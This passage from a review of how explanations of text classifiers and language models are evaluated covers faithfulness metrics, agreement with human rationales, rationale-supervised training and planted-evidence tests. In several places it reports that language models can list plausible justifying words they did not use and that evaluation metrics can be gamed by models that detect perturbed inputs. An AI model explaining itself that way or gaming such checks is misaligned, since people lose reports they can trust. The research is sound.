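Carton and colleagues say their results may reflect a problem with the human rationales, with the metrics, or with what the model learned. The case against the metrics is strong because removing the most important words from a text can make it quite unlike anything in the training data. The model's output may then change because the text is strange rather than because the missing words mattered.

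Ju and colleagues also object to metrics that delete words and record the change in the output, because this procedure is itself an explanation method, known as leave-one-out when it deletes one word at a time. Such a metric therefore measures how closely one explanation method resembles another.

The researchers tested this with a BERT classifier on SST-2 and three explanation methods. Leave-one-out deletes a word. Marg replaces it with alternatives to which BERT assigns a high probability in that position. HEDGE replaces the other words with padding, a meaningless filler token. The researchers then changed how the metric altered the text. Higher scores are better in every column.

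| Method | Metric deletes important words | Metric replaces important words | Metric pads unimportant words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.541 | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Marg | 0.477 | 0.391 | 0.928 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | 0.978 |

Each method beats the others when the metric alters the text in the same way the method does, so someone could make a particular method win by choosing the metric that matches it. Ju and colleagues conclude that researchers should not use such metrics to rank explanation methods.

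LIME and comprehensiveness both work by deleting words, which may give LIME an advantage on that metric and so weakens the ERASER result. But this can't account for all of the difference, because gradient scores don't involve deletion and still beat attention on comprehensiveness in all five datasets in the ERASER table, while trailing it on AUPRC in four. The gaps are smaller than LIME's, and on FEVER the AUPRC difference is negligible.

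Problems with the faithfulness metrics do not make agreement with people a better measure of faithfulness. The argument from the four cases doesn't rely on these metrics, and Ju and colleagues also reject human rationales as a basis for ranking methods. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, because researchers can't observe a model's decision process directly and their indirect tests make different assumptions. One way to check such tests is to plant known evidence in the data.

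### Language models that explain themselves

A language model can classify a text and then list the words that supposedly influenced its answer. Its training data includes a great deal of human argument, so it may be able to pick words that would make a good justification whether or not it used them to classify the text.

*Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues, 2024) compared such lists with importance scores computed from the model's attention weights and gradients. The researchers used versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In the main comparison, each method selected as many words as the annotators had marked. To test faithfulness, the researchers masked the selected words and measured how often the predicted label changed, which they call the flip rate.

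In their experiments, Mistral's accuracy on e-SNLI before any training on the task was 31%, about what guessing among three labels would achieve. Masking every word of the input changed none of Mistral's predictions, so no prediction depended on the text. Yet the words it listed had an F1 of 0.40 against the human rationales, and its gradient scores had an F1 of 0.46, both well above the 0.27 for random words. The masking and agreement tests differ slightly, because the agreement scores used explanations of the correct label rather than the predicted one. Masking may also have changed the probabilities without changing the predictions.

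Before training on the task, several models nearly always predicted the same label, so the flip rate could not measure how faithful any explanation was. Fayyaz and colleagues therefore trained the models on each task and repeated the tests. The table shows Llama 3 after training on e-SNLI and on MedicalBios, in which the model identifies a person's medical occupation from a short biography. Input×Gradient multiplies each input value by its gradient.

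| Selected words | e-SNLI F1 | e-SNLI flip rate | MedicalBios F1 | MedicalBios flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed by the model | 0.30 | 22.3% | 0.60 | 16.1% |
| Attention | 0.29 | 29.7% | 0.30 | 10.7% |
| Gradient | 0.45 | 45.0% | 0.42 | 15.2% |
| Input×Gradient | 0.49 | 46.0% | 0.47 | 18.8% |
| Random | 0.27 | 28.3% | 0.22 | 0.9% |
| Human rationale | 1.00 | 51.0% | 1.00 | 22.3% |

On e-SNLI, the methods that agreed best with people also had the highest flip rates, meaning that masking the words they picked changed the most predictions. The words the model itself listed matched the human rationales slightly better than random words did, but masking them changed fewer predictions than masking random words. The model did not always list the number of words it was asked for, which may have lowered its flip rate.

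On MedicalBios, the model's lists agreed with people much better than Input×Gradient did but had a slightly lower flip rate. The percentages are consistent with 18 and 21 changed predictions out of 112. Llama 2's results show the same pattern, again with a difference of about three texts. These differences are too small to show that the model's lists were less faithful, but the lists' much better agreement with people did not come with a higher flip rate.

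The bottom row is more favourable to human rationales. Across the three trained models and three datasets, masking the human rationale changed at least as many predictions as masking any method's selection in eight of nine cases. These models often depended on words people consider important. But nearly half of Llama 3's e-SNLI predictions stayed the same when the human rationale was masked, while masking the whole input changed 81%.

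In *Lost in Interpretation*, Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2026) varied the language of the explanation while keeping the text and task the same. They translated examples from e-SNLI, FEVER and HateXplain into Chinese, Hindi, Arabic and Bengali. They had versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 predict a label, copy the supporting words from the text and write a short explanation, either in the language of the text or in English. The copied words stayed in the language of the text in both cases, so the researchers could compare them directly.

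Asking for an English explanation changed which words the models copied. In this study, comprehensiveness is the share of predictions that change when the researchers mask the copied words. It fell in all 24 combinations of task, language and model, and 19 of the falls were statistically significant. Token F1 with human rationales rose in 16 of the 24. For Qwen on Hindi FEVER examples, F1 rose from 0.197 to 0.243 while comprehensiveness fell from 0.579 to 0.101. Accuracy hardly changed in any combination.

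The copied words also became better at supporting the prediction by themselves, again in all 24 combinations. A change in length would not easily explain both results, because a shorter selection is usually both less sufficient and less comprehensive. Banerjee and colleagues think asking for English leads the models to select words that make a neat summary rather than words the prediction depends on.

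In their breakdown of individual examples, comprehensiveness tended to fall whether agreement with people rose or fell. For Qwen on e-SNLI, F1 rose and comprehensiveness fell in about 41% of examples, while both rose in 7%. Both fell in another 22%, and F1 fell while comprehensiveness rose in only 12%. On HateXplain, both fell in 51% of examples. Agreement was therefore a poor guide to comprehensiveness, but the two did not reliably move in opposite directions, so the results support a more modest claim than the trade-off they describe between plausibility and faithfulness.

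In one Arabic example, a good explanation has low agreement with the human rationale. The claim is that Cairo is the capital of Egypt. The model copied only the words meaning "its capital is Cairo", while the human rationale also included a statement that Egypt is in North Africa. F1 was 0.33, but masking the copied words changed the prediction.

### When agreement is worth measuring

For some models, we know which words the prediction could have used. In the design by Lei and colleagues, one part of the model selects words and another predicts the label from those words alone. DeYoung and colleagues regard such selections as faithful by construction, so they report only agreement scores for them. If the selection is faithful, only the left-hand column of the four-case table applies, and high agreement does mean that the model used human-like evidence.

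This guarantee is limited, because the predicting part may use only some of the words it receives. The selecting part also processes the whole text, so its choice of words could encode information about the label. For example, it could select a comma for every positive review and a full stop for every negative one, and the predicting part could learn this code. DeYoung and colleagues add the condition that the two parts are independent, which is hard to guarantee when they are trained together. Measuring agreement with human rationales is useful here, because a selection of punctuation would score badly.

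Agreement can also be informative about methods that were not trained on human rationales. Ju and colleagues accept that when a gradient or deletion method matches human marks, the similarity may well come from the model's own reasoning. This doesn't justify inferring that poor agreement means a poor explanation. It also doesn't apply to methods trained on rationales, because they can reproduce human habits directly.

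If the explanation method stays the same, changes in agreement may show how the model is changing. As Fayyaz and colleagues trained their three models on FEVER, the agreement of Input×Gradient with human rationales rose along with accuracy, with correlations between 0.70 and 0.97. The models were probably learning to use more of the evidence people use. For the words that the models themselves listed, agreement showed no consistent pattern.

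The most practical defence of comparing explanations with human rationales is that people have to use the explanations. A moderator with a few seconds per post needs to see highlighted words that make sense, and agreement with human rationales is a reasonable proxy for that. Banerjee and colleagues asked bilingual annotators to rate how convincing they found explanations, and the ratings correlated with token F1 at 0.67.

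In *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* ("XAI" stands for explainable AI), Jin and colleagues (2023) argue that plausibility is risky because a convincing explanation makes people more likely to accept a prediction, whether or not it is right. If developers choose the method with the most plausible explanations, they will also get more plausible explanations of wrong predictions, which Jin and colleagues call misleading explanations. Plausibility is a popular criterion. In a review of papers that introduced explanation methods between 2014 and 2020, 68 of the 181 with a quantitative evaluation used it.

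Their argument has a mathematical part. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time and an AI system 90% of the time. The doctor accepts the system's suggestion if its explanation seems plausible and otherwise relies on her own judgment. If explanations are equally plausible for right and wrong suggestions, she might accept 70% of both:

team accuracy = 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 80% = 87%

This is a weighted average of the two accuracies, so it cannot exceed the higher one. Making every explanation more plausible only moves the team's accuracy closer to the system's 90%, which the hospital could get by using the system alone, without explanations.

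Now suppose she accepts 95% of the right suggestions but only 30% of the wrong ones. She then accepts a right suggestion in 85.5% of all cases and rejects a suggestion, right or wrong, in 11.5%. If she decides correctly in 80% of the cases where she rejects the suggestion, she adds another 9.2%, and the team's accuracy is 94.7%. The team can be more accurate than either member alone only if explanations of right suggestions are more persuasive than explanations of wrong ones.

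Jin and colleagues also have data from 35 neurosurgeons who graded brain tumours from MRI scans. The surgeons saw the system's suggestion with a heatmap meant to show which image regions it was based on, and rated from 0 to 10 how well the heatmap matched their own judgment. The average rating was 6.45 when their final decision agreed with the system and 3.82 when it did not. This fits the claim that plausible explanations persuade people, but surgeons who already agreed with the system may have rated its heatmap higher for that reason. Jin and colleagues adjusted for how easy each scan was, but that doesn't rule out this possibility.

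A separate test compared 16 explanation methods on a tumour-grading task. Methods with higher average plausibility also produced more misleading explanations. This is almost bound to happen when the predictions are fixed, because making explanations more plausible overall also makes the explanations of wrong predictions more plausible. All of this evidence comes from medical images, and highlighted words may affect readers differently.

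An implausible explanation can be more useful than a plausible one when the model has learned something wrong. Jin and colleagues give the example of a classifier that identifies a bee from the flower beside it. An explanation that highlights and names the flower would score badly against human rationales, but it would show the user what is wrong with the model.

They would still use plausibility as a step towards measuring usefulness. For instance, if users need to catch errors, researchers can test whether explanations are more plausible for correct predictions than for wrong ones. Two earlier medical imaging studies by the same group found little sign of this. One found no statistical difference in plausibility between correct and incorrect predictions, and the other found correlations of only about 0.3 to 0.4 between plausibility and prediction quality.

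For text classifiers, this test requires the misclassified texts that researchers sensibly leave out when they compute token F1. These texts have no reference rationale for the wrong label, so people would have to rate how convincing the explanations are.

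## When models are trained to match the rationales

Agreement with human rationales is harder to interpret when the model has learned from rationales of the same kind. Zaidan and colleagues used rationales to improve a classifier in 2007, and newer methods such as Supervised Rational Attention (SRA), from Eilertsen and colleagues, train a model to give higher importance scores to the words people marked. These methods are meant to make the model rely on the evidence people use, but it can also learn to produce scores that match human rationales without changing how it makes predictions.

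### The combined loss

A neural network learns by adjusting its parameters to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are. Training on rationales adds a second term:

total loss = classification loss + λ × explanation loss

The classification loss is small when the model gives the correct label a high probability, and the explanation loss is small when the importance scores match the human mask. The weight λ sets how much the explanation loss counts, and λ = 0 gives ordinary training. Each training step has to recompute the importance scores and how each parameter affects them, so researchers mostly use attention or gradients rather than slower methods such as LIME.

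Suppose a classifier gives the invented review an 80% probability of being positive. Its classification loss is −ln(0.80), or 0.223. Suppose also that the scores in the first table are attention weights, rescaled to add up to 1, so that "moving" has 0.34, "slow" 0.20, "truly" 0.15 and "ending" 0.05. Ferreira and colleagues divide the mask by the number of marked words, so each of the three marked words has a target of 1/3 and every other word has a target of 0. The explanation loss is the average absolute difference between the weights and these targets, here 0.093. With λ = 1, the total loss is 0.316.

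Training can lower this total by moving weight from "slow" to "ending" and "truly", or by raising the probability of "positive". The formula does not measure whether the prediction depends on the three marked words.

Other versions differ in which scores they train and how they measure the mismatch. *HateXplain* trains some of the 12 attention heads (parallel sets of attention weights) in BERT's last layer. Eilertsen and colleagues train a single head in the eighth layer, use squared differences and set λ to 10. They apply the explanation loss only to offensive or hateful posts with rationales, so the head has no target attention weights for normal posts. For graded rationales, Muscato and colleagues also try a loss that compares two probability distributions.

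### What the score measures after training

Once a model has been trained on rationales, a high AUPRC on held-out texts shows that it has learned to predict which words annotators mark. This is useful if a moderation tool needs to highlight evidence, but it doesn't show whether the model's decisions have changed. ExpNet, which Mihaila trained on rationales, is a separate network from the classifier it explains, so its agreement with annotators can improve while the classifier stays the same.

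SRA changes the classifier, but it can greatly increase agreement with human rationales with little effect on classification. When Eilertsen and colleagues raised λ from 0 to 10, the trained head's token F1 rose from 0.122 to 0.648, while the classifier's own F1 remained fairly stable. The classifier may have switched to different evidence without its accuracy changing. But this version of BERT has 144 attention heads, and one can change a lot without much effect on the prediction.

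In a comparison using figures from *HateXplain*, SRA has a higher token F1 than ordinary BERT (0.651 versus 0.497) and better sufficiency, but a lower AUPRC (0.753 versus 0.778) and lower comprehensiveness (0.417 versus 0.447). These results don't clearly support the claim that SRA's explanations are more faithful.

*Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* includes a model trained on human rationales as a baseline. The table compares this baseline with the paper's own method, which uses no human rationales, and with Shapley value sampling, a method related to SHAP, applied to an ordinary classifier.

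| Source of the scores | Film reviews: AUPRC | Film reviews: comprehensiveness | INAS: AUPRC | INAS: comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on human rationales | 0.670 | 0.638 | 0.557 | 0.396 |
| The paper's own method | 0.567 | 0.851 | 0.445 | 0.697 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.442 | 0.827 | 0.309 | 0.587 |
| Random | 0.316 | 0.238 | 0.220 | 0.191 |

The model trained on rationales agrees best with human rationales on both datasets but has lower comprehensiveness than the paper's own method. Each method does best on the metric that most resembles its training. The first is trained to match the rationales, while the loss in the paper's method penalises the model if it can still predict the label after the selected words are removed, which is close to what comprehensiveness measures.

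### Does agreement carry over to other explanation methods?

If a model really relies more on the marked words, explanation methods not used in its training should also agree better with people. Ferreira and colleagues tested this with a RoBERTa-based sentiment classifier trained on SST-2, running each version 15 times. They trained the model to make one of three kinds of scores match the rationales: attention in the top layer, attention rollout (which combines attention weights from all layers), or Input×Gradient. They then explained each model with methods not used in its training, including DecompX, which traces each word's contribution through the whole network.

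They trained the models in two ways. "Added loss" is the combined loss above, with λ chosen for good classification. "Constrained" training minimises the classification loss while keeping the explanation loss close to the lowest value the model can reach. The table shows agreement with human rationales as ROC-AUC, where random scores would get 0.5. The last two columns show classification F1 on SST-2 and average F1 on four other review collections (Movie Reviews, Yelp, IMDB and Amazon).

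| Training | Attention | Rollout | Input×Gradient | DecompX | F1 on SST-2 | F1 elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.356 | 0.279 | 0.507 | 0.585 | 0.944 | 0.901 |
| Added loss on attention | 0.786 | 0.279 | 0.506 | 0.584 | 0.943 | 0.910 |
| Added loss on rollout | 0.370 | 0.287 | 0.508 | 0.586 | 0.941 | 0.909 |
| Added loss on Input×Gradient | 0.446 | 0.276 | 0.538 | 0.580 | 0.941 | 0.904 |
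| Constrained attention | 0.876 | 0.282 | 0.515 | 0.576 | 0.945 | 0.898 |
| Constrained rollout | 0.632 | 0.891 | 0.676 | 0.769 | 0.911 | 0.881 |
| Constrained Input×Gradient | 0.639 | 0.429 | 0.815 | 0.613 | 0.916 | 0.820 |

With the added loss on attention, agreement with human rationales more than doubled for attention, barely changed for three other methods, and rose slightly for ALTI, from 0.590 to 0.645. Average precision gave similar results. A layer-by-layer check showed that the training improved agreement only in the top layer.

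In the invented review, for example, the top layer could put most of its attention on "moving" after lower layers had carried information from "but" to that position. The attention weights would then match the annotator's marks, yet "but" could still decide the prediction.

A constraint on rollout is much harder to satisfy in this way because rollout involves every layer. Agreement rises for all the methods in the table, which is good evidence that the model relies more on the marked words. But F1 falls by about 0.03 on SST-2 and 0.02 on the other collections. Constraining Input×Gradient lowers F1 even more on the other collections, and on Movie Reviews it drops from 0.910 to 0.758.

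The added loss on attention slightly improved F1 on the other collections, but apparently not by making the model rely more on the marked words. Ferreira and colleagues found that it mostly reduced the number of runs that did badly on new kinds of text. They also found no correlation between a model's agreement with rationales and its F1 on these texts. They conclude that earlier work overstated the link between this kind of training and reliance on human evidence.

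The experiments covered only one model on one task, and an algorithm had built the SST-2 rationales from phrase ratings. Better rationales might reduce the loss of accuracy, but they would not stop a model from matching the rationales only in its top layer.

### Do rationales improve classification?

Training on rationales shows a model where the evidence for each label is, so it should learn more from each annotated text than it would from the label alone. This matters when labels are scarce. The model should also depend less on words that happen to go with a label in the training data but may not elsewhere. Some earlier results support this. Kamp and colleagues cite 2022 work by Carton, Kanoria and Tan that found accuracy gains of 0.4% to 3% on three tasks.

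Kamp and colleagues tested BERT, ModernBERT and two small generative models, Pythia and GPT-Neo. They made 14 tasks from six datasets and trained each model on each task three times, with and without a loss that pulled last-layer attention towards the rationales. Training on rationales raised the average F1 in 27 of the 56 combinations of model and task, roughly what we would expect by chance if it made no difference. The percentages they report imply that ten of these gains were consistent across runs, five of them for BERT.

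The best result supports the argument about spurious words. The task was to recognise arguments about controversial topics such as the minimum wage, where a model can easily learn a topic's vocabulary instead of what makes a sentence an argument. Training on rationales raised BERT's F1 by 14% on new topics, but by only 1% on topics seen in training. But none of the other three models improved on new topics, so the benefit depends heavily on the model.

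Kamp and colleagues also expected more informative rationales to help more. They measured informativeness with ERASER's sufficiency formula, applied to the correct label. For BERT, datasets with more sufficient rationales tended to show larger gains, but with only six datasets the correlation was not statistically significant (r = −0.49, p = 0.33). The other models showed little or no correlation.

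For individual texts, the pattern was often the reverse of what they expected, with the model right more often when the rationale was least sufficient. This is partly due to the formula, because the probability of the correct label can fall a long way only if it was high for the whole text, and in that case the model was probably right. The result still supports their conclusion that sufficiency is a poor guide to which rationales will help, but it doesn't show that uninformative rationales are better for training.

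The study does little to test the argument about scarce labels, because every task had at least 4,000 training texts and rationales should help most when there are far fewer.

A hate speech classifier may treat any mention of a minority as hateful, so group names are a common source of spurious evidence. One test is how well the classifier separates toxic posts that mention such groups from normal posts that mention them. In *HateXplain*'s results, training BERT's attention on rationales raised this score from 0.762 to 0.807. In Eilertsen and colleagues' experiments, the score stayed between 0.711 and 0.722 as λ went from 0 to 100, so SRA had almost no effect on this problem.

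### Narrowing the gaps between groups

Talukdar and colleagues used rationales to make explanations agree with people more evenly across posts about different groups. They took HateXplain posts about eight groups, including women, Jewish people and refugees, and computed the mean AUPRC for each. Their gap is the difference between the groups with the highest and lowest means. Their loss has three terms:

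total loss = classification loss + 0.2 × rationale loss + 0.5 × adversarial loss

For the rationale loss, an extra output layer learns to predict which words annotators marked. For the adversarial loss, another extra layer learns to predict which group a post is about from the model's internal representation, while training adjusts the representation to make that prediction harder. Talukdar and colleagues then measured agreement with Integrated Gradients and SHAP, neither of which is used in the loss. The table shows what each loss term contributed.

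| Training of RoBERTa | Integrated Gradients AUPRC | Gap | SHAP AUPRC | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification only | 0.55 | 0.058 | 0.47 | 0.049 |
| With rationale loss | 0.58 | 0.052 | 0.50 | 0.043 |
| With adversarial loss | 0.56 | 0.036 | 0.49 | 0.028 |
| With both | 0.59 | 0.030 | 0.52 | 0.020 |

The rationale loss mainly raises agreement, while the adversarial loss accounts for most of the narrowing of the gap. With Integrated Gradients, the rationale loss alone narrows the gap by 0.006 and the adversarial loss alone by 0.022. Classification F1 also improves slightly in this comparison. Agreement rises even for explanation methods not used in the loss, unlike in most of the results from Ferreira and colleagues.

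But even the modest effect of the rationale loss is uncertain. The appendix gives different results, an AUPRC of 0.55 and a gap of 0.061, for what should be the same version of the model (rationale loss but no adversarial loss). By those figures, the rationale loss did not help. Talukdar and colleagues ran each model with a single random seed and computed SHAP scores for only 1,000 posts, so small differences between groups could easily be noise. They also didn't measure comprehensiveness, which would have helped show whether the model relied more on the marked words.

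### Checking a claim of better explanations

Anyone judging a high agreement score should check whether the explanation method, or the model whose scores it uses, was trained on the same set of annotations. If so, the fair comparison is with other methods trained on those annotations, because an advantage over LIME on an ordinary classifier may come only from having learned the annotators' habits. The connection can also be indirect. Rehman and colleagues first train attention on human rationales, then on the words their own explanation method ranks highest. Agreement between the attention weights and that method is then no longer independent evidence for either.

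Agreement should also improve for an explanation method not trained on rationales. The table uses *HateXplain*'s results, as reprinted by Eilertsen and colleagues, for BERT and a BiRNN, an older kind of network that reads text in both directions. For the "trained" rows, the researchers trained attention on rationales and used LIME only afterwards.

| Model | Attention AUPRC | LIME AUPRC | Attention comprehensiveness | LIME comprehensiveness |
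|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiRNN, ordinary | 0.643 | 0.650 | 0.278 | 0.308 |
| BiRNN, trained on rationales | 0.841 | 0.685 | 0.281 | 0.343 |
| BERT, ordinary | 0.778 | 0.747 | 0.447 | 0.436 |
| BERT, trained on rationales | 0.626 | 0.722 | 0.424 | 0.500 |

For the BiRNN, attention's AUPRC rises by 0.198 and LIME's by 0.035. Attention's comprehensiveness barely changes, so the words it now ranks highest affect the prediction no more than those it ranked highest before. The small rise for LIME suggests that the model may now rely slightly more on the marked words. For BERT, both explanation methods agree less with the rationales after training, although LIME's comprehensiveness rises.

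A rise in comprehensiveness is reassuring only if nobody trained the model to achieve it. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) shows that comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores can improve dramatically while a model's predictions and explanations for ordinary texts stay the same. Their method detects texts with words missing and changes the model's confidence only for those. Goodhart's law is the idea that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it. They did not study token F1 or AUPRC, but their result means that comprehensiveness can't settle the question by itself.

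Comprehensiveness can also rise because a model has become more confident, since a higher starting probability has further to fall. Researchers can check for this by deleting the same number of random words. They can also test the model without importance scores, by deleting the words annotators marked and comparing how far the probability falls in the model trained on rationales and in an ordinary one. If it falls further in the model trained on rationales, and random deletions don't produce the same difference, that model probably depends more on the marked words.

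## What can be measured where no rationales exist

Token F1 and AUPRC need a reference rationale, and most texts that language models process have none. Often this is only because annotation is expensive, but for some tasks people could not produce a useful reference at all. Researchers can instead mark rationales in a few texts themselves, ask experts to judge finished explanations, or plant evidence in the data so they know in advance what the model has to use.

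### Where annotation runs out

Evaluating explanations of a classifier requires one mask per text, but a model that writes an answer requires one for every token it produces, because different words may matter for each. Suppose a prompt has 500 tokens and the answer has 200. The first output token can depend on 500 earlier tokens and the last on 699, because the model also reads what it has already written. A complete reference would require 200 masks and 119,900 yes-or-no marks. Annotators would also have to explain choices that nobody makes consciously, such as "the" instead of "a". Sarti and colleagues avoided most of this work in translation by looking only at output tokens that depend on earlier sentences. Such tokens are harder to isolate in an essay.

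Some labels do not depend on particular words. A reader may recognise an author's style, or notice that an essay's paragraphs are in the wrong order, without being able to mark the evidence. Models can learn such patterns too. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a rule about a certain kind of noun phrase at a certain position in the text. Even if an explanation highlighted the right words, a reader would struggle to work out the rule from a dozen highlights. Better annotation would not help, because the problem is using highlighted words as the explanation.

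Annotation also requires people who read the language and know the field. The Hindi, Telugu and Portuguese rationales in X-MuTeST and HateBRXplain are all for hate speech, so they are no use for testing explanations of a medical classifier in Telugu. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) put the cost of an expert study of ten court cases at thousands of euros. In specialist fields, even the labels can be wrong. In one earlier dataset of human rights cases, they found that only 652 of the 3,549 training cases labelled as non-violations were non-violations. Most of the others were inadmissible, so the court had never decided whether there was a violation.

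Human rationales can't test importance scores for a model's internal components, because people mark words rather than parts of a network. Researchers can instead remove components and measure how the model's accuracy changes. Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, score each attention layer by how much its output differs from its input. In earlier work they cite, removing eight attention layers from the language model Mistral lowered its average accuracy only from 0.703 to 0.697. Removing eight MLP layers, which process each position separately, lowered it to 0.534.

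### The same few tasks

The comparison needs human rationales, so researchers reuse the tasks that have them. Chiang and Lee, Ferreira and colleagues, and Mihaila tested explanation methods on sentiment in SST-2. Muscato and colleagues, Talukdar and colleagues, and Banerjee and colleagues used HateXplain, and e-SNLI is a common choice for inference.

Highlighted words suit these tasks because a single insult or word of praise often determines the label. A method that favours striking words therefore has an advantage that it may lose on other tasks. The ranking of methods already varies among annotated tasks. In ERASER, attention agreed best with people on Movie Reviews, while LIME did on e-SNLI. A ranking based on film reviews is therefore weak evidence of how the methods would rank on contracts or scientific articles.

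ERASER's test sets are also public, so web text used to train language models since their release could include the texts, labels and rationales. A model that had memorized a review's label might not need the evidence in the review to predict it. If the model had memorized the rationale, it could reproduce the annotators' words when prompted for an explanation, which would raise its token F1 regardless of how it reached the answer.

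Public access to the data doesn't show that any of this has happened. Researchers could test for it by annotating new texts of the same kind under the same instructions and checking whether a model agrees with people less on those texts. Namazov and colleagues used only models with published weights, partly to keep their own data from contaminating future models.

### Marking a few texts for one study

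A small set of new annotations can be enough to answer a narrow question. Tropeano and colleagues studied pruning, which makes a model smaller and faster by removing parts of it. They removed up to 16 attention layers, one at a time, from five language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. At each step they measured accuracy and computed LIME and SHAP explanations on eight datasets.

Four annotators each marked eight texts per dataset. Three of these were the same for everyone, to measure agreement, and the other five were different for each person. That makes 23 different texts per dataset and 184 in total, with each annotator marking 64. The table shows how well the annotators agreed on the shared texts.

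| Dataset | Task | Overlap ratio | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy | Multiple-choice science questions | 0.666 | 0.664 |
| ARC Challenge | Multiple-choice science questions | 0.365 | 0.378 |
| OpenBookQA | Multiple-choice questions | 0.443 | 0.385 |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions | 0.294 | 0.290 |
| TweetEval | Sentiment | 0.384 | 0.352 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | Sentiment | 0.399 | 0.326 |
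| SST-2 | Sentiment | 0.426 | 0.391 |
| RTE | Inference | 0.402 | 0.409 |

The values in the overlap column are evidently similarities, where 1 means identical marks. The paper calls them "Jaccard distance", but they rise with alpha, and a distance should fall as agreement rises. For one pair of annotators and one text, an overlap of 0.40 corresponds to a token F1 of 0.57, so the ceiling for an explanation method is low on most of these datasets. Each row comes from only three texts, and a different three could easily change the order of the datasets.

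Pruning had little effect on how well the explanations matched the annotators' marks. Token F1 fell slightly as the researchers removed more layers, mainly when they selected only the top 10% of words. Precision, recall, overlap and AUPRC were fairly stable. Comprehensiveness changed much more. For Mistral on TweetEval, LIME's comprehensiveness was 0.214 in the full model, 0.268 without eight of its attention layers and 0.077 without twelve. Accuracy rose from 0.457 to 0.536 over the same range. For Llama 3 on BoolQ, comprehensiveness fell from 0.384 to 0.088 with one layer removed but was 0.342 with four removed, while accuracy stayed at about 0.82 throughout.

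Tropeano and colleagues suggest that pruning mostly preserves the ranking of the words but changes how much the model relies on them. Their other results only partly support this, because the top-ranked words usually changed more as the researchers removed more layers. Agreement with human rationales can stay the same despite such changes if one word that people didn't mark replaces another. The researchers also point out that pruning tends to make the models less confident, which lowers comprehensiveness by itself. The study is still a good example of a change that shows up in another measure but not in agreement with human rationales.

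Whether 23 texts are enough depends on the size of the effect. If the spread and correlation are the same as in the earlier example of two methods, the 95% interval for the difference in token F1 between a full and a pruned model would extend about 0.06 on either side. So a small set can detect a large drop in agreement, but it can't rank two methods whose scores differ by 0.03. Marking 64 texts per person takes little time compared with the study's computing, which took more than 6,000 hours on graphics processors.

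### Asking an expert to judge the explanation

Experts can also judge an explanation without first marking a reference rationale. Namazov and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation, reaching an F1 of 0.77, and then extracted rationales with two methods. MaRC searches for a short selection of text that is enough for the prediction and whose removal would change it. ISR runs several explanation methods on each text and keeps the selection that changes the prediction most when masked.

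The study used ten cases, five about the right to a fair trial and five about respect for private and family life. One lawyer, Expert A, read the facts of each case and extracted the passages that supported a violation. A second lawyer, Expert B, then saw only the extracted passages, in 30 sets: one per case from each of Expert A, MaRC and ISR. For each set, Expert B judged whether the passages supported a violation and whether they were sufficient to conclude that one had occurred. Four legal experts had developed the guidelines for these judgments on twelve pilot cases.

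ISR's rationales failed on both criteria in nine of the ten cases, and MaRC's in seven. Many were fragments such as "stated that, based" or part of a date. Expert A had selected whole paragraphs or long passages that kept the order of events, and Expert B found these far more sufficient. Expert A's selections were also shorter overall than MaRC's (3,959 tokens compared with 5,183).

MaRC nevertheless did well on faithfulness metrics. Its normalised comprehensiveness was 0.78, compared with 0.62 for ISR and 0.45 for random selections, partly because MaRC searches for text with exactly this property. When the researchers removed the selected words and retrained the classifier, ISR did better than MaRC, but neither was the best method.

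Namazov and colleagues conclude that the model's reasons differ substantially from those of legal experts. That is plausible, but Expert B's judgments can't establish it, because a lawyer can't tell whether the classifier relied on half a date or the extraction method picked the wrong words. Some of the fragments may also result from the settings, which allowed ISR to select passages as short as five tokens.

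Direct judgment has an advantage over token F1 because an expert can accept two different selections as good reasons for the same decision, while token F1 penalises every departure from the reference. But an expert has to judge each new method's explanations, whereas a reference can be reused. With only one judge, the study also can't measure how often another lawyer would have disagreed.

The researchers tested whether language models could do Expert B's job. The table shows each model's agreement with Expert B as Cohen's kappa, with 95% intervals in brackets. In the columns marked "with examples", the model also saw Expert B's assessments of the other four cases about the same right.

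| Judge | Sufficient, no examples | Sufficient, with examples | Supportive, no examples | Supportive, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.40 (0.05 to 0.71) | 0.30 (0.00 to 0.60) | 0.29 (−0.04 to 0.60) | 0.12 (−0.10 to 0.35) |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 0.22 (−0.07 to 0.53) | 0.20 (−0.14 to 0.55) | 0.03 (−0.18 to 0.29) | 0.13 (−0.13 to 0.41) |
| Gemma 2 (27B) | −0.03 (−0.35 to 0.31) | 0.20 (−0.15 to 0.53) | −0.23 (−0.55 to 0.10) | 0.15 (−0.13 to 0.42) |

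Only one of the twelve intervals is clearly above zero. Examples helped Gemma but lowered Llama's agreement on both questions. Thirty sets from ten cases are too few to distinguish a fairly good judge from a useless one, so Namazov and colleagues advise against taking such judgments at face value. All three models date from 2024 or earlier. Newer ones might do better, but a researcher would still have to check them against experts first.

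### Planting the evidence

None of these approaches shows which words the model used. Planted evidence comes closer, because the researcher puts a feature into the data, checks that the model relies on it, and then tests whether an explanation method finds it.

Suppose a researcher inserts the made-up token "#1" into the invented review and trains a classifier on data in which every text containing "#1" is labelled "positive". Once tests confirm that the classifier relies on "#1", the token becomes the reference rationale. An explanation that ranks "moving" first and "#1" second has a precision of 0 at k = 1 and an average precision of 0.5. An annotator might well prefer this explanation, even though it wrongly ranks "moving" above "#1".

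Bastings and colleagues turned this idea into a protocol for finding shortcuts, which are rules that a model learns from its training data but that fail when the data change slightly. It has six steps:

1. Choose a type of shortcut, such as a single token that determines the label.
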